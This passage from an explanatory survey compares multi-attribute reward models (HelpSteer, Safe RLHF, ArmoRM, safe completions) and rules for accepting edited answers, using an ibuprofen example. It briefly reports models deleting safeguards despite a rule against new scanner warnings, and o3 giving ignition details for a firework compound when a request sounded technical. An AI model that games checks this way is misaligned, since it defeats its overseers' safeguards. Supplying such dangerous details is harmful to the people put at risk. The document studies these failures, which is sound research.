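*HELPSTEER* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early dataset that scores attributes separately. Most earlier datasets recorded only which answer people preferred, so a reward model could learn to favour long answers without anyone noticing. For *HELPSTEER*, about 200 annotators marked 37,120 answers from 0 to 4 on five attributes: helpfulness, correctness (all the relevant facts and no errors), coherence, complexity (the expertise needed to write the answer) and verbosity (the amount of detail).

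The following year, in *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), at least three people rated each of 21,362 answers on the same attributes. A 340-billion-parameter reward model trained on these ratings picked the better answer 92.0% of the time on RewardBench, a standard test, the best result at the time. Agreement between annotators, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.79 for helpfulness and correctness but only 0.43 for coherence and complexity, even after the team discarded about half of all annotations. The coherence and complexity scores are therefore less reliable than the other two.

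Because the model predicts marks on a fixed scale, a drop of one point should mean roughly the same thing for any request, but Bradley–Terry scores can only be compared between answers to the same request.

People also seem to find separate questions easier to answer. In *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), crowdworkers agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety when they judged the two separately, compared with 61.7% when they gave one overall preference.

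### What a correlation of 0.943 hides

In HelpSteer2, helpfulness correlated at 0.943 with correctness and 0.060 with verbosity, compared with 0.853 and 0.256 in the original HelpSteer. Wang and colleagues suggest that factual accuracy matters more once nearly every answer is coherent, and that length influenced the HelpSteer2 annotators less.

The correlation between helpfulness and correctness doesn't justify tracking helpfulness alone, because it comes from comparing different answers. These vary a lot in overall quality, which raises or lowers both scores together. A draft and its revision are usually much more alike, so much of this shared variation disappears.

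Suppose each score is the sum of a part that reflects general quality and a part specific to the attribute. A correlation of 0.943 between helpfulness and correctness then means that general quality accounts for about 94% of the variation in scores between answers. If edits change the general part only as much as each specific part, the changes in helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.5. If those changes are also normally distributed and centred on zero, the two scores move in opposite directions in a third of edits. Even with a correlation of 0.943, they would move in opposite directions in about 11% of edits.

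A correlation near zero can also hide effects. Extra detail may help someone who wants a tutorial and annoy someone who wants a yes or no. These effects cancel out across many requests, so we can't tell from the 0.060 correlation whether a particular edit was right to add or remove detail.

Neither dataset has an attribute for honesty or safety. A model trained on them could reflect the missing warning about ibuprofen only in a lower score for correctness, and perhaps for verbosity.

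### The Real Madrid question

Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, found that helpfulness and honesty had a correlation of 0.715 in their data but disagreed in 24.2% of samples. A normal distribution with the same correlation would give 24.6%.

Researchers trained a language model with separate output layers for helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness, and compared the layers' answers. One request came with a passage and asked what Real Madrid's president thought about Ronaldo's contract. The helpfulness layer's answer included interpretation of the passage and speculation about Ronaldo's future, while the honesty layer's answer contained only what the passage stated. Editing the second answer into the first would make the text sound more helpful but add material that isn't in the passage.

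On another request, to scan files for credit card numbers, the two attributes favoured the same changes. The helpfulness layer's script had a faulty installation command and displayed the card numbers on screen. The honesty layer's version recorded only which files contained them, which was safer and more useful. The correlation of 0.715 averages over both kinds of case.

The researchers also trained a model by reinforcement learning on the equally weighted sum of the three rewards. Its helpfulness score rose from 0.580 to 0.676, but honesty fell from 0.304 to 0.292 and truthfulness from 0.189 to 0.146. The model with separate layers improved on all three, to 0.639, 0.369 and 0.248. MODPO, which also combines objectives with weights but trains differently, improved on all three too, so the weighted sum can't fully explain the declines. Reward models produced all of these scores, and nobody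 checked them against human judgements of honesty.

### Weights that depend on the request

With fixed weights, safety counts as much in a question about algebra as in one about medicine. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, let the weights vary. Their model, ArmoRM, predicts 19 attribute scores, including honesty, safety and verbosity. A small second network reads only the request and gives each attribute a weight $g_i(x)$. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. The final score is

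$$R(x,y) = \sum_{i} g_i(x)\, r'_i(x,y), \qquad r'_i = r_i - c_i\, r_{\text{verbosity}}$$

Most of the attribute scores rose with verbosity, so the team chose each constant $c_i$ to make the corrected score uncorrelated with verbosity across a reference dataset.

A draft and its revision answer the same request, so they get the same weights. The change in the total score is therefore the sum of one contribution per attribute, $g_i(x)\,\Delta r'_i$, and a developer can see which gains outweighed which losses.

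The length correction can hide a loss, though. Suppose $c_i$ is 0.4 for honesty, and a revision deletes a caveat, which lowers the honesty score by 0.3 and verbosity by 1. The corrected honesty score rises by 0.1. Uncorrected scores are therefore better for detecting losses.

ArmoRM has 8 billion parameters and scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the single-score model it was built on. But the second network learned its weights from overall preferences. If people who ask medical questions tend to prefer confident answers, it can learn to give honesty a low weight on those questions.

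The significance of a score change also depends on the reward model. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining reward models, found that the scores of paired answers typically differed by 4 to 10 points on one popular single-score model but by only 0.02 to 0.10 on ArmoRM. A tolerance of 0.1 would be negligible on the first model but would allow almost any loss on ArmoRM. A developer can set the tolerance for each model by scoring harmless rewordings and measuring how much the scores change.

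*Zero-Shot Privacy-Aware Text Rewriting via Iterative Tree Search* (2025) uses ArmoRM's reward score to evaluate candidate rewrites. A search that uses only the final score can still choose an edit that improves one attribute while degrading another, even though ArmoRM has calculated the attribute scores that would reveal the decline.

### Newer designs

More recent models learn the attribute scores and the overall score together. *PRAGMA-VL* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this for questions about images, using separate outputs for helpfulness and harmlessness and weights that depend on the query. On pairs whose scores differed by at least two points, its model matched the weighted labels 96.3% of the time, compared with 79.1% for a single-output model and 85.5% for one that learned the attributes first and the combination afterwards.

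GPT-4o wrote the labels, so these figures show how well each design predicts GPT-4o's labels. Before a later adjustment, the labels gave some queries a weight of 1 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness. With those weights, an edit could make an answer much more harmful without changing the total score. This is a particular risk when an innocent question, such as the one about ibuprofen, can receive a dangerous answer.

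Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, attached two sets of outputs to one network. One learns an overall score $r_s$ from preferences, and the other learns attribute scores from HelpSteer2. They first tried averaging the scores of two separate models, but the attribute model was weak enough to drag the results down when picking the best of many answers. Joint training fixed this. They also proved that, under certain assumptions, a high overall score guarantees a minimum average attribute score:

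$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} r_i(x,y) \;\ge\; c\, r_s(x,y) - \varepsilon$$

This is reassuring about general quality but gives no protection against mixed edits, because it covers only the average.

### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

The developer has to choose a rule for deciding which edits to accept, whatever model produces the scores. The most familiar rule is the weighted sum, which accepts an edit if $\sum_i w_i \Delta_i > 0$. Whether it accepts the ibuprofen edit therefore depends on the weight given to honesty.

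An alternative is to multiply the scores. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI used a product to train GPT-5. Earlier models had learned either to comply with a risky request or to refuse it, depending on what the user seemed to want. One of them, o3, gave full technical details for igniting a firework compound when the request read like an engineering problem, but refused when a slight rewording made it sound suspicious. The new reward depended on the answer instead:

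$$r = h \cdot s$$

Safety, $s$, runs from 0 for a severe violation of OpenAI's policy to 1 for full compliance. Helpfulness, $h$, also runs from 0 to 1. An answer can get a high $h$ by doing what the user asked or, if that would be unsafe, by explaining why and offering useful alternatives. An answer with $s = 0$ receives no reward, however helpful it is.

The researchers compared two models that differed only in their safety training, and compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking. Three to five people judged the answers to each of 2,000 real prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy.

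| Comparison | Rated safe: refusal training | Rated safe: safe completions | More helpful: refusal training | More helpful: safe completions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched models | 87% | 90% | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking | 85% | 90% | 32% | 56% |

Unsafe answers also became less dangerous. On 620 prompts about biological risks, an automatic grader judged 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers to pose moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. However, the matched model trained on safe completions was slightly less safe on openly malicious requests about illicit behaviour.

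These are good results for safe completions as a whole, but weaker evidence for multiplication, because the comparison was with refusal training rather than another formula. The method also included an earlier training stage that taught the model to choose between a full answer, a limited one and a refusal. None of the tests measured honesty.

For the ibuprofen edit, with marks divided by 10, the product of helpfulness and safety rises from $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.40$ to $0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.48$, so the rule accepts the edit. Proportional changes determine whether the product rises, and a 60% rise in helpfulness outweighs a 25% fall in safety. The rule would still have accepted the edit if safety had dropped almost to 0.5, or if honesty had dropped to zero, because honesty isn't in the product.

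When honesty is included, the product falls from 0.32 to 0.24, so the edit is rejected instead of accepted. Adding style as well reverses the decision again, because the product then rises from 0.16 to 0.216. A product penalizes scores near zero more than a sum does, but when no score is near zero, a large gain in one attribute can still hide a loss in another.

OpenAI's own helpfulness score might well have caught this particular edit, because it considers the user's underlying well-being. The example uses only perceived helpfulness.

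### Floors and penalties

A floor rejects any revision that scores below a set level on an attribute. If the floor for safety is 0.7, the confident "yes" fails because it scores 0.6, however helpful or stylish it is.

Safe RLHF started from a similar idea. Dai and colleagues trained a reward model $R$ for helpfulness and a separate cost model $C$ for harm, in which a cost above zero means a harmful answer. They wanted the most helpful model whose every answer had $C \le 0$. Since reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this for every answer, they limited the average instead:

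$$\max\; \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] + d \le 0$$

The setting $d$ controls how strict the limit is. To enforce it, training maximizes $R - \lambda C$ while adjusting the penalty $\lambda$, which rises when average cost exceeds the limit and falls when the model is safe enough. COVER similarly raises the weight of a neglected attribute.

Over three rounds, the share of harmful answers from Alpaca-7B, a small early model, fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges also found the answers more helpful. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed penalties, from 0.01 to 100. Very high and very low penalties sacrificed one goal for the other, and in GPT-4's evaluations, even the moderate ones did worse than the adjustable penalty.

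A limit on the average still allows very safe answers to offset harmful ones. Agnihotri adds that penalty methods often enforce their limits weakly or swing back and forth around them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF has no formal guarantee that the trained model will meet its limit, and aims to provide a guarantee that holds with high probability. Another follow-up, *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), leaves the model unchanged and makes the trade-off while the model writes each answer.

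For a single edit with $\lambda$ fixed, a penalty of this kind is another weighted sum. The ibuprofen edit gains 3 points of helpfulness and loses 2 of safety, so the rule accepts it whenever $\lambda$ is below 1.5. A floor applied to each text doesn't have this problem, but it ignores any loss above the floor, such as a fall in safety from 0.95 to 0.71.

### Strict priority

Strict priority is the lexicographic ordering that Vamplew and colleagues described. Under this ordering, even the smallest gain in the first priority outranks any gain in the second, as *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) explains. *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026) replaces Safe RLHF's penalty with priorities in training, ranking safety above helpfulness.

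The rule keeps the ibuprofen draft if safety or honesty comes first, but accepts the "yes" if style comes first. The developer therefore has to justify the order, just as they would have to justify the weights in a weighted sum.

Exact ties are also rare when a model produces the scores. Two equally safe answers might differ by 0.001 on safety, and helpfulness would then never count. Treating small differences as ties solves this but lets losses build up over successive edits. With a tolerance of 0.5 points on a 10-point scale, a revision with a safety score of 7.6 ties with a draft at 8.0 and can win on style. The next revision, at 7.2, ties with the one at 7.6 and can win the same way, even though it would lose to the original draft.

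### Non-regression

A non-regression rule accepts an edit only if

$$\Delta_i \ge -\tau_i \quad \text{for every measured attribute } i$$

where $\tau_i$ is the tolerance for that attribute. Usually the edit must also improve something. ReFeed's training filter was stricter, since it required a gain on every attribute. The ibuprofen edit fails on both honesty and safety at any reasonable tolerance.

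Tolerated losses can add up here too, so the rule should compare each new version with both the original draft and the previous version.

Non-regression checks and minimum-score floors catch different failures. An edit that raises safety from 0.2 to 0.3 passes a non-regression check, but a floor above 0.3 would stop the system from showing either version to a user.

The next table applies the rules to three revisions of the ibuprofen draft. The first is the confident "yes". The second keeps the warning, improves the tone and asks which tablet the user takes. The third is similar but shortens the point about kidneys, which makes it clearer but lowers its safety mark by 0.5. Its marks are 7.5 for safety and 8 for honesty, perceived helpfulness and style.

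| Rule | Confident "yes" | Warning kept | Warning shortened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight average | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Helpfulness × safety | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Penalty, $\lambda = 1$ | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Penalty, $\lambda = 2$ | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| Safety floor of 0.7, then helpfulness | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| Strict priority, safety first | Reject | Accept | Reject |
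| Non-regression, no tolerance | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| Non-regression, tolerance of 0.5 | Reject | Accept | Accept |

All the rules accept the second revision, so the choice of rule matters less when the editor can produce revisions like it. The two strictest rules reject the third revision, even though it is a reasonable trade for many readers.

### The cost of strict rules

Some edits have to lower an attribute's score. If a user asks for a shorter text, a non-regression rule that covers completeness could reject every shorter version. In Constitutional AI, a rule that protected the helpfulness score could have rejected the revision that removed instructions for hacking a neighbour's wifi.

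It makes sense to limit how much each attribute can decline, and to vary those limits by task. For a medical answer, a developer might allow almost no loss of honesty or safety but a fairly large loss of style. When a user asks for a shorter text, completeness can fall by roughly the amount they asked to cut. These limits still need justification, but they are easier to explain to a user than a weight of 0.36.

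Noise in the marks causes more rejections. Suppose an edit truly improves all four attributes by half a point, and the errors in each mark are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5. Each attribute then has a 24% chance of appearing to fall, so a rule with no tolerance rejects the edit 67% of the time. Averaging four marks per attribute for each version cuts this to 28%. Using single marks but tolerating drops of up to one point cuts it to about 7%, but the rule then misses a real one-point loss half the time.

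Learned scores can be noisier than that. Dai and colleagues' cost models correctly identified the more harmful of two answers in only 70–76% of test pairs. If edits were equally hard to judge, a rule relying on such a model would get the direction of the safety change wrong about a quarter of the time.

The opposite error becomes more likely when a loop keeps generating edits until one passes. With the same noise and a one-point tolerance, an edit that lowers safety by two points has a 7.9% chance of passing the safety check. If the loop generates ten such edits, the chance that at least one passes is 56%. Scoring the accepted edit again, with marks that weren't used to select it, would catch most of these harmful edits.

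More scores don't help if nobody measures the affected attribute or if the judge misses the loss every time. For example, a rule against new scanner warnings didn't stop models from deleting safeguards.

### Accepting parts of a revision

A revision often combines good and bad changes, so rejecting all of it discards the good ones. A system that judged the changes in the ibuprofen edit separately could keep the warmer tone and reject the rest.

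The benefit of judging changes separately grows with the number of changes in a revision. If a revision makes ten independent changes and each has a 5% chance of doing harm, about 40% of revisions contain at least one harmful change. A rule that accepts or rejects whole revisions would reject all of those, even if it detected harm perfectly, although most of their changes were sound. Judging each change separately would reject only the 5% of changes that are harmful.

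Changes often depend on each other, however. One may delete the definition of a term while another adds a sentence that uses it. Two changes can also do harm together that neither does alone. If the same warning appears at the beginning and end of a draft, deleting either copy loses little. A system that compares each deletion with the draft separately could therefore accept both and remove the warning.

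Testing every combination is impractical, since ten changes allow 1,024 of them. A method that needs fewer checks is to apply the changes one at a time and, after each, compare the text with the changes kept so far to the original. In the example, the first deletion would pass and the second would fail. The order of the changes affects which ones are kept, and ten changes require ten checks instead of one.

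Edits that pass individually can also add up to a different text, as they did in the civility experiments by Ziegenbein and colleagues. A system that accepts edits separately therefore has to score the finished text against the first draft, with the same tolerances it would apply to a single large edit.
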